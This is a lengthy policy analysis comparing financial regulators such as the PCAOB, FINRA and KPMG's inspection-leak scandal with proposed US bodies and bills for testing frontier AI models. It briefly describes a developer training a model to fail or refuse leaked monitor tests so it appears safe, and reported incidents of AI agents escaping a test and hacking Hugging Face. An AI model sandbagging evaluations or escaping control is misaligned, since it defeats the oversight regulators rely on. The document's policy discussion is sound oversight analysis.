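The 2016 leak did the most damage because it came while KPMG's staff could still change the files. Auditors then had 45 days after signing a report to assemble the final file, and the staff used the remaining days to improve files they knew inspectors would open. That year the PCAOB made no criticisms of how KPMG had checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had been a weak point for years. It also singled out two audits for their unusual quality, both of which Sweet had reviewed. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found that six had checked the loan allowances badly. The sample was small and the banks were different, but the contrast suggests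 that most of the apparent improvement was false.

A developer that obtained a monitor's private test questions could fake a result in the same way, by training its model to do badly on them or refuse them so that it looked safe. The PCAOB did not catch the leak itself. In February 2017 Sweet warned a KPMG partner about an inspection, and the partner suspected he had inside information. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB.

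KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty on June 17, 2019. The settlement also covered widespread cheating on internal training exams. Some auditors had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). In April 2022, the PCAOB fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved (PCAOB, 2022). It was the largest fine the PCAOB had imposed on an individual in a settled case.

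A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in March 2019, and the judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. Wire fraud requires the theft of property. After a 2022 appeals ruling in another case, prosecutors conceded that they had not proved the PCAOB's confidential information was property. The appeals court sent the case back for dismissal on December 5, 2023 (King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023)). By March 2024 judges had also thrown out the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty, including Holder, who had already served eight months (Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024)). Congress should therefore make it a specific crime to leak an AI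 monitor's unpublished tests or a developer's secrets, because general fraud law may not cover either.

#### What the case shows about hiring

KPMG's recruits were valuable to the firm because of what they knew and could copy. They did not trade leniency for jobs, which is the pattern the study of bank regulators' careers looked for.

A year's paid wait between jobs would have made Sweet's 2015 list useless by the time he arrived at KPMG. Tests of AI models also go out of date quickly, so the same wait would protect an AI monitor fairly well against leaks by departing staff. But it would not have stopped Wada, who still worked for the PCAOB. By 2016 he was inspecting a different audit firm, so he had no obvious need for KPMG's list, and tighter limits on who could open it might have prevented the leak. An AI monitor could let only the people running a test see its questions, and log every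 download. It could also keep spare tests in reserve, which is in effect what the PCAOB did when it picked ten new banks.

In 2016 Sweet also sent a KPMG partner the PCAOB's confidential comments on another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win a similar client. AI developers worry that a tester who has seen one company's unreleased model will go to work for a competitor, and KPMG's behavior shows that the worry is reasonable.

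### Shrinking the accounting board

Audit firms had fought Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair from 2022, who was known for strict standards, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Sibayan (2025). In April 2025 House Republicans proposed to abolish the PCAOB, give its work to the SEC and end the levy. On May 22 the House passed the plan by 215 votes to 214 as part of a large tax and spending bill (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025). The SEC had set aside up to $100 million to take over the work, a quarter of what the PCAOB was spending (Flook, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*, 2025). On June 19 the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not qualify for the fast-track budget procedure and would need 60 votes, and the Senate dropped it.

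Since then the SEC has shrunk the PCAOB using powers it already had. Williams left in July 2025. In December the remaining members voted to cut the 2026 budget by 9%, reduce the workforce and halve their own pay (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025)). The chair now earns about $323,000 and the other members about $317,000. On January 30, 2026, the SEC filled the vacant chair and replaced three of the four sitting members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY, one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects, and Mark Calabria, a new member, came from the White House budget office, according to the SEC (2026).

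The new leadership has asked which parts of a recent standard on audit firms' quality controls are unnecessary, and has announced an overhaul of inspections. In August the PCAOB said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it approved a plan to focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm, and a 2027 budget of $350 million that still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be 12% below the 2025 budget.

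Some of these changes are defensible. The PCAOB chair's old salary was far above the president's $400,000, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had objected to the members' pay in 2007. Nobody has shown that the audit firms arranged the changes. But while the levy kept the firms from withholding money from their inspector, it did not protect the PCAOB from the official who approves the levy. Automatic federal spending cuts also reduce the PCAOB's budget, by 5.7% in 2026, although by statute the levy is not public money.

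### FINRA

FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches trading for manipulation and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and FINRA's more than 3,000 members pay over $1 billion a year in fees. FINRA has paid its chief executive more than $2 million a year.

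FINRA's board has more than 20 governors. Under its bylaws, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it, and member firms elect some of the industry governors. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its disciplinary decisions, but it does not approve FINRA's budget, although it does approve the PCAOB's. FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so investors can look up a broker before investing.

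Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that, despite warnings from several sources, it had missed chances to stop Allen Stanford, who sold investors about $7 billion in fraudulent certificates of deposit. FINRA had also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding the fraud in his investment business, which was outside its jurisdiction. Madoff had once held senior positions in FINRA's predecessor. The SEC missed Madoff's fraud too, despite detailed tips, so these failures do not show that a government agency would have done better.

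### Hassabis's essay

Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14, 2026, while the White House was still improvising its response to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. He proposed a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organization under federal supervision. The new body would set the benchmarks that define frontier models and revise them as models improve. Developers would at first submit those models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, the same limit as in Trump's June order. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States.

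The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other dangerous abilities, and might also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with the tests that bear on national security. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter. The body would at first write them in consultation with the developers, and later build the capacity to write its own and keep them secret. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. Foreign and open models would face the same tests if they were powerful enough, which would close a gap reportedly left by the White House framework.

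Industry would probably pay most of the cost, because Hassabis wants enough money for world-class staff and large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The essay does not say how many seats, if any, the developers would hold, though Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) assumes they would hold some.

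Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's idea. So did Block's co-founder Jack Dorsey and the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya, according to Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a stronger body, a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis's plan would initially let developers refuse, which may explain some of its popularity with them.

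Hassabis told Axios that talks with the administration were going well and that the body could ideally be working before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). Within a week, according to Fortune, Bloomberg reported that the SEC would oversee it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy treated a new regulator as imminent in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Instead, the White House announced its Accord in September, and in early December Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA for AI among ideas that people had suggested.

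### Would it be quicker and better staffed?

The PCAOB's start supports the claim about speed. Congress gave the SEC 270 days to get it ready, the SEC certified it on April 25, 2003, and it began limited inspections of the four largest firms that year. Unlike the NRC and the Safety Board, it inherited no staff. But it needed a statute first, and an AI body with any power to compel would need one too.

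The PCAOB's record on rules is much less encouraging. In 2003 it adopted, as a stopgap, quality control standards written by the accountants' own professional association, and it did not adopt a replacement until 2024. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that the replacement has since been delayed and that the new chairman wants to revise it. An AI body could not update its tests every quarter if a supervising agency had to approve each update. Congress would have to let the body change its tests without approval and require the supervisor's approval only for general rules.

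Pay is the strongest argument in Hassabis's favor. Even after the cuts, the PCAOB pays its members more than the civil service scale allows, and its proposed 2027 budget is 35 times the Center's annual appropriation. A body with that much money could run long, expensive tests on every frontier model and still have plenty left to pay engineers. But good pay did not keep Sweet from leaving for a partnership at KPMG, and the SEC halved the members' salaries in a single budget. Exempting an AI monitor from the civil service scale, as bank supervisors are, would bring much of the same benefit without a private corporation.

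### Who would write the rules, and who would pay?

The body Hassabis proposes would at first write its tests with the companies it was testing. That is sensible early on, since they know the models best, but a developer that helps write a test learns how to prepare for it. The PCAOB's history suggests that a temporary arrangement with the industry can last two decades. The essay also leaves open who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. Developers with a say in that decision could postpone it indefinitely by asking for better tests.

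FINRA's funding model would not transfer well either. FINRA has enough members that it can risk offending one of them, while an AI body would have only five or six. The PCAOB also oversees a few dominant firms, four of which audit most large listed companies, but it avoids this problem by charging the firms' customers.

An AI monitor could also charge the industry's customers. If, for illustration, it needed $100 million a year and charged the 2,000 largest business customers of frontier models in proportion to their spending, the average bill would be $50,000. A customer responsible for 2% of the spending would pay $2 million, compared with $16.7 million or more for a developer under the earlier arrangements. Some of the biggest customers, such as Microsoft, are also developers or investors in them, but none would pay enough to have much influence over the monitor. The obvious objection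 is that the customers have done nothing wrong. Atkins says in a statement released by the SEC (2026) that the PCAOB's levy "functions as a tax", and a tax on 2,000 companies would give each of them a reason to lobby against it.

### A private body without a law behind it

FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, but federal AI law has no comparable set of safety rules for a private body to enforce. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws the same lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), and would allow self-regulators a narrow role under public oversight. During the voluntary phase of Hassabis's proposal, a developer that disliked a test result could stop submitting models.

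The compulsory phase would raise legal difficulties. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in a preliminary decision, that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the expulsion. A private AI body that barred a model from the American market would probably need a similar government review, and so lose some of its speed. Coordinating a slowdown would be riskier still. Courts have sometimes shielded securities self-regulators from antitrust law because the SEC supervises them, but rival AI companies that agreed to slow down through a body without statutory backing would have no such protection.

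The choice of supervisor also matters. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission both supervise self-regulatory organizations, the latter for futures brokers, though Fortune describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate work to such organizations and oversee them. No agency has such a power over AI. The SEC has no particular expertise in AI models, and its treatment of the PCAOB since 2025 shows how much a supervisor can change the body it oversees without a new law. A statute for an AI body could at least set a minimum budget and require the supervisor to explain any cut publicly.

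## Bills to write the existing Center into law

The SEC could shrink the accounting board, but only Congress could abolish it. The US Center lacks that protection because no law established it. Three House proposals from the summer of 2026 address its legal status or its duties. Two come from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence. His short bill would write the Center into law on roughly its present terms. His 269-page draft, written with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorize five times as much money and let the Center charge developers. The third proposal, from two other members, would have the Center track how much AI research AI systems do on their own. Under all three, a developer could still refuse to let the Center test its models.

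### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, on June 18 with sponsors from both parties. A week later the House Science Committee took up a rewritten text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The new text gives the commerce secretary 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. The bill's entry for the table of contents still has "Standards" in place of "Security", apparently by mistake.

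The secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint a director within three months. The bill calls for relevant experience but sets no term, gives the Senate no role and does not limit dismissal. It also adds no rules about the director's past or future employers.

Testing would remain voluntary for developers, but the director would have to offer those outside hostile countries an agreement under which the Center tests their systems, in secret or openly, for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill would turn some of the Center's present work into legal duties, requiring the director to evaluate American systems and those of foreign adversaries and compare their progress toward capability milestones. This is capability monitoring, although the director would choose the milestones. The Center would have 180 days to define which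 systems the law covers, in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency. The bill sets no computing threshold, so the definition could be based on what models can do.

The bill gives the director no power to regulate, make rules or enforce anything, but it would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. The director could also send assessments to the National Security Council without going through the Commerce Department. This would help an office that was left out of both a national security memo and the Gold Eagle program in 2026. But a director whom the secretary can dismiss at any time will hesitate to send the White House something the secretary dislikes.

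### What the Center could publish

The director may publish any evaluation but is not required to. Under a separate clause, the Center may not make public any information that a developer shares with it without the developer's consent. That information is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and no federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate the activity it concerns.

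The text does not make clear whether a test score counts as the developer's information. Suppose a company lends the Center an unreleased model, and the model takes over a simulated network in every attempt. The Center could argue that it produced the score itself, and the company could reply that the score describes something it supplied in confidence. A cautious government lawyer would ask the company's permission before disclosing the score. The problem would not arise with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which the Center downloaded itself. The clause would therefore matter most for unreleased American models, which the public already learns least about.

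The ban on regulatory use goes further than the rule for National Transportation Safety Board reports, which cannot be used in damages suits but which the FAA can still act on. Under H.R. 9363, if a company volunteered a model for testing and the tests revealed a serious danger, the Commerce Department might have to find other evidence before restricting the model. Developers will share more if their data cannot be used against them. That is a good reason to bar fines based on what they volunteer, but not to stop officials from acting on a dangerous finding.

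Two provisions, however, would support the Center's independence. Publications would go through NIST's normal internal review, where practicable, so staff would have a written procedure to cite if an official asked them to soften a result. The secretary would also have to report to two congressional committees each year on new capabilities that could affect national security, though the secretary, not the director, would write that report.

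One added sentence could fix most of this by stating that the Center owns the results it produces and requiring it to publish them within a fixed time, except for trade secrets and details useful to attackers.

### Authorized money and actual money

Congress funds most agencies in two steps. An authorizing law creates or continues a program and usually states how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriations act, usually annual, provides the money. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, but the Center would get none of it until the appropriations committees acted. They could also keep funding at the present level, which Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives as up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The Center already receives money without an authorization. House rules let members object to such spending, but the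 House routinely waives those rules. In practice, an authorization gives a program's supporters a funding level to argue for.

If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, as assumed earlier, $20 million a year would pay for about 67 engineers and no computing. The bill allows at most 15 staff on special pay, up to the vice president's salary of just under $300,000, and puts everyone else on the ordinary federal scale. Read literally, the limit of 15 applies to everyone hired under that part of the bill, not only those on special pay. This is surely a drafting error, since NIST's existing law has a nearly identical sentence about its own special hires. Six years at $20 million comes to $120 million, while Britain's October 2026 Budget alone added about $160 million to UK AISI's funding.

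Members at the committee's meeting knew the figure was low. Obernolte called his own bill's amount "insufficient" and offered two amendments, one raising it to $100 million a year and one lifting the cap on experts. He withdrew both, saying it was too early to know the right numbers. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on repaying loans, which matters because the Center has borrowed as much as Congress gives it in a year.

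The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, thought the Center might need even more than the amendments proposed, but he wanted to avoid anything that would "undermine future progress on the bill" (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). The obstacle was evidently the House floor, where the majority leader decides which bills get a vote. The House Majority Leader's *119th Congress Floor Protocols* require bills that authorize spending to include an end date, and leaders expect good-faith compliance before they schedule a bill. That probably explains why the Center would expire five years after enactment. Babin did not name a rule that fixed the amount at $20 million, which may have been the sum the sponsors thought Republican leaders would accept. The protocols apply only to the Congress that ends in January 2027, so a Democratic majority could choose a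 different figure.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much larger plan, the discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), three weeks before the committee met. It would also put the Center into law, but as a different kind of agency.

| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Inside NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
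| Money authorized | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, available until spent |
| Fees | None | From large developers and licensed auditors |
| Specially paid experts | 15 at most | No limit |
| Director | Chosen by the commerce secretary | Chosen by the commerce secretary |
| Testing of models | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
| Other information | What developers volunteer | Also compulsory reports of safety incidents, and auditors' reports |
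| Required publication | None | Periodic summaries of auditors' findings |
| Yearly report to Congress | Written by the secretary | Written by the director |
| Expires after | 5 years | 3 years |

The auditors would be independent verification organizations (IVOs), private firms that the Center would license to examine developers' safety practices. Licensing them is the main reason to move the Center out of NIST, which does not regulate anyone. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes the result as a regulatory agency with broad power to make rules for auditors. One drawback of the move is that the Center would leave a scientific agency with established review procedures and sit closer to the secretary, whose department promotes American business.

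The fees would fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in over $500 million the year before. These companies could not refuse to pay or choose a different overseer, so the fees would be closer to those for nuclear licensing than to those of the savings bank agency that depended on Washington Mutual. The Center could spend the money without an annual vote in Congress. But the draft says only that the director "may" set fees by a formal rule, so a director who opposed the Center's work could set none, much as Russell Vought tried to cut off the consumer bureau's funding. Appropriators might also see the fees as a reason not to provide the $100 million. Even so, a second source of money would make the Center harder to close.

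The draft repeats H.R. 9363's ban on publishing a developer's information or using it to regulate. That fits badly with the Center's new job of referring violations to the attorney general, because a developer could argue that the ban covers evidence it gave the Center. The drafters would need to exempt information that the law requires companies to hand over.

The draft's plan for the Center attracted less opposition than its provision that would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Democrats criticized the override, while Republicans objected that regulation could hurt innovation. Bullock considers the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far but thinks the loss of state laws makes it harmful overall as written.

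### Tracking AI research done by AI

In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, explains that leading companies use their own AI systems, often models the public has not seen, to write code and run experiments, and that the government has no reliable way to tell how fast this use is growing.

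The bill would have the Center track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, and test this ability whenever it evaluates a model before release. Federal evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures on the work AI does, including estimates of how much of it is done without human review and how developers made those estimates.

The methods are essential because two developers with identical review habits could honestly report very different figures. If AI systems make 1,000 changes to a company's code in a month and people check only the 100 largest, which account for 80% of the work, then the unreviewed share is 90% by number of changes but 20% by amount of work. A trend would also be meaningless if a company switched methods halfway through.

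Figures like these could show officials that a company's research was speeding up months before testers received the nearly finished model, and the company could supply the figures without handing over an unreleased model. But the evaluators could only request them, as part of voluntary testing agreements. If H.R. 9363 also became law, its confidentiality clause would probably cover the companies' answers, so the public might never see them.

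At its June meeting, the House Science Committee adopted part of this proposal through Whitesides's amendment to H.R. 9363, which directs the Center to assess trends in autonomous AI research, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. The separate bill would add the requests for figures and the tests before release.

### Is a modest law worth passing?

The sponsors' main argument is stability. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Obernolte told a hearing it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to start its own agency, and that he wanted the Center to have a long-term mission. Readers can check how much stability H.R. 9363 would provide against what has happened to the Center since June 2025.

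| What happened to the Center | Would H.R. 9363 have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Officials renamed it and rewrote its mandate | Yes for the name, partly for the mandate |
| The White House removed a director after four days | No |
| Officials deleted an announcement of testing agreements | No |
| Officials told it to stop publishing assessments | Not reliably, since publication is optional and the director has no job protection |
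| Gold Eagle and a national security memo left it out | Perhaps, if the White House honored its right to take part |
| Its appropriation stayed at $10 million | No |

The bill would protect the Center's existence far better than its judgment. This still has some value, because skilled people are more likely to join an office that the next secretary cannot abolish. Bullock also argues for acting early because, if AI turns out to threaten national security within a few years, the federal government will need expert staff and experience of overseeing developers, and it cannot build either in a few months. Even a weak statute would start that process. This argument is weaker for the Great American AI Act, which would last only three years. If it passed in early 2027, it would expire about a year after the next president took office.

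A modest law is also much easier to pass. The committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0. Lofgren called it "critical legislation" (Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*), and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already backed the idea.

The argument against H.R. 9363 is that Congress might treat the problem as solved. A safety group made a similar complaint about the larger draft, saying it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). H.R. 9363 would also give every developer a legal veto over publication, at least of the information it supplies, which developers now have to negotiate for. If the publication clause were fixed, the bill would be a useful first step. The version the committee approved would make the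 Center more secure, but the Center would still fail the test of independence from developers, and a later Congress would have to undo the confidentiality clause before it could turn the Center into a stronger monitor.

### Where the bills stand

None of the bills has become law. H.R. 9363 is awaiting a vote by the full House. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, and none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. The rules for developers went into the FRONTIER Act, which is before a different committee. Obernolte talked about combining the pieces for a December vote, and in late November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that he still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027.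 Whitesides and Harrigan introduced their bill after the June committee meeting, so it would probably need to join a larger package to pass this year.

Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Senate's version, the Future of AI Innovation Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the bill would authorize the Center to develop guidance and performance benchmarks. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 but went no further.

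Any bill that is not law by January 3 dies and must be reintroduced. The new Congress would probably be friendly to this one. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Whitesides now co-chairs an AI safety caucus that seven Republicans helped to found (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). But many of the incoming Democrats want far more than a legal footing for the Center. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

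## Bills to give the government power over model releases

Under H.R. 9363, a developer could still refuse to let the Center test its models. Five other bills would require testing of the most advanced models. Three were competing for attention in early December 2026. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. The other two would have the National Security Agency or the Energy Department do the testing.

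All three leading bills would place a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ most in who tests the models and when.

| | FRONTIER | SAFE | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers that the government licenses | Government evaluators stationed inside the company | Private verifiers |
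| Who employs the tester | The developer hires the verifier | The government | A private firm |
| When | At least every six months, whatever the release schedule | Before the company uses a model itself or releases it | Before release |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Models must meet them | Set through the approval process |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | The commerce secretary | The regulator, by withholding approval |

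Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover who would pay MONITOR's verifiers, or what SAFE and MONITOR would require the regulator to publish. The commerce secretary would appoint FRONTIER's regulator, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, without a Senate vote. SAFE's and MONITOR's regulators would also be in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will.

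Of the three bills, only SAFE would clearly create a government monitor, because its evaluators would test models directly. FRONTIER would give officials a great deal of secondhand information about developers.

### FRONTIER's private verifiers

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on "very large" developers, defined as companies that, with their affiliates, took in more than $5 billion over the past 36 months and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company must meet both tests, so a start-up that had spent $12 billion but taken in only $2 billion would not need a verifier, however capable its model. It would fall into a lower tier, where developers must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check that they follow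 it. The under secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a type of licensed private firm that also appears in the Great American AI Act draft, and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO must send a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, which leaves the developer less room to negotiate the wording. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the problems the IVO found, and the IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish it with redactions and send the under secretary a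 summary that includes the IVO's opinion. The under secretary can read the full report and review redactions that seem too broad, but the government's copies are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

The under secretary could also order an extra IVO assessment at any time to check a finding, see whether a developer had made a promised fix, or follow up on an incident or a large change to a model.

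FRONTIER would fill one gap in voluntary testing by having its verifiers examine the risks of models that a company uses only in-house. Developers would have to send the under secretary a summary of those risks about every three months and report any serious safety incident, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours.

But the bill would not require anyone to run the same tests on every developer's models. Each IVO would judge whether a company's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and fixes are adequate, and would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a license. If one IVO tested OpenAI's models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and another tested Google's with 50 million, officials could not compare the results or follow a trend. However, the under secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to impose a shared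 set of tests.

The standard is also loose. The bill accepts risk mitigation if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. On a simple reading, a model that would bring $300 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. Few people would accept that risk for the country, but this wording would make it hard for a regulator to reject the model.

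#### Five clients for the whole market

An applicant for a license must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. The under secretary must revoke the license if that independence is compromised, or if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. In the second case, an IVO can keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it also encourages them to report every conceivable one, and officials could miss a serious warning among many minor ones.

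The bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct, and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But under the bill, a careless IVO risks little beyond losing its license.

In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, argues that the best answer to a fast-moving technology is a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for outcomes. Competition would help if the public were the customer, but the developer picks the verifier. The July text sets no minimum contract term and doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO that writes harsh reports. Even a single IVO paid equally by all five leading developers would get a larger share of its income from each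 of them than the Office of Thrift Supervision got from Washington Mutual. With five IVOs, each might have only one client.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report every year on this market, including how many IVOs exist, whether they have enough capacity, and how independent they are. GAO is a good choice because no developer or commerce secretary controls it. But it could only advise Congress, and its report might arrive after a developer had changed verifiers. Most of the problem would go away if the under secretary assigned an IVO to each developer and paid it from a compulsory charge.

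The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a different plan that also relies on private assessors. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of assessors from nothing. This is persuasive while there are so few developers, but private verifiers would make more sense if 50 companies were training frontier models.

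#### An office without a budget

The June draft would have given the Center $100 million a year to oversee the verifiers. FRONTIER moved the job to a new under secretary and dropped the funding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists nine sections, none of which includes an appropriation or special hiring power. Large developers would pay a registration fee, but it may cover only the cost of the register. The new office would have to write three sets of rules and judge the methods of the country's best AI testers, while hiring on the ordinary federal pay scale and relying on money that Congress had not yet authorized. Another bill could supply the funds, and the sponsors originally planned a larger package, but if FRONTIER passed alone, the office would start with almost no staff.

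#### The emergency order

FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or in-house use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, after which the secretary must make a fresh finding to renew it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones would be crimes.

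FRONTIER would bar other federal officials from restricting a frontier model on these grounds. In June, the administration used export law to control Anthropic's models and phone calls to limit OpenAI's launch. Under the bill, most such disputes would go through a procedure that requires written reasons and involves a judge, although officials could still claim that an export control rested on other grounds.

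The safeguards are weaker than they look. A provisional order can last two and a half times as long as the 18 days for which the Commerce Department controlled Anthropic's models, so a president could impose controls for that long again without making a final finding. The secretary must consult the under secretary but can act without the under secretary's agreement. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published test methods relevant to the risk. This gives the secretary an incentive not to publish methods, because the secretary could then act on less evidence. Congress could remove that incentive by requiring the department to publish its methods within a year.

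#### What Trahan changed

Trahan has been reworking the bill since the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would widen the duty to report incidents and require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with few people involved. Trahan published a summary of the changes on November 19 but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not signed on, so the best-known bipartisan bill on frontier AI may lose its Republican backer.

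### SAFE's evaluators inside the company

The SAFE draft would embed government evaluators in the companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at reactors. They would test each model before internal use and again before release. SAFE is the only one of the three bills under which the government would test models that a company uses only internally.

Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. That provision matters after the summer's incidents because a company whose test model breaks into a stranger's computers would owe damages even if no regulator had noticed.

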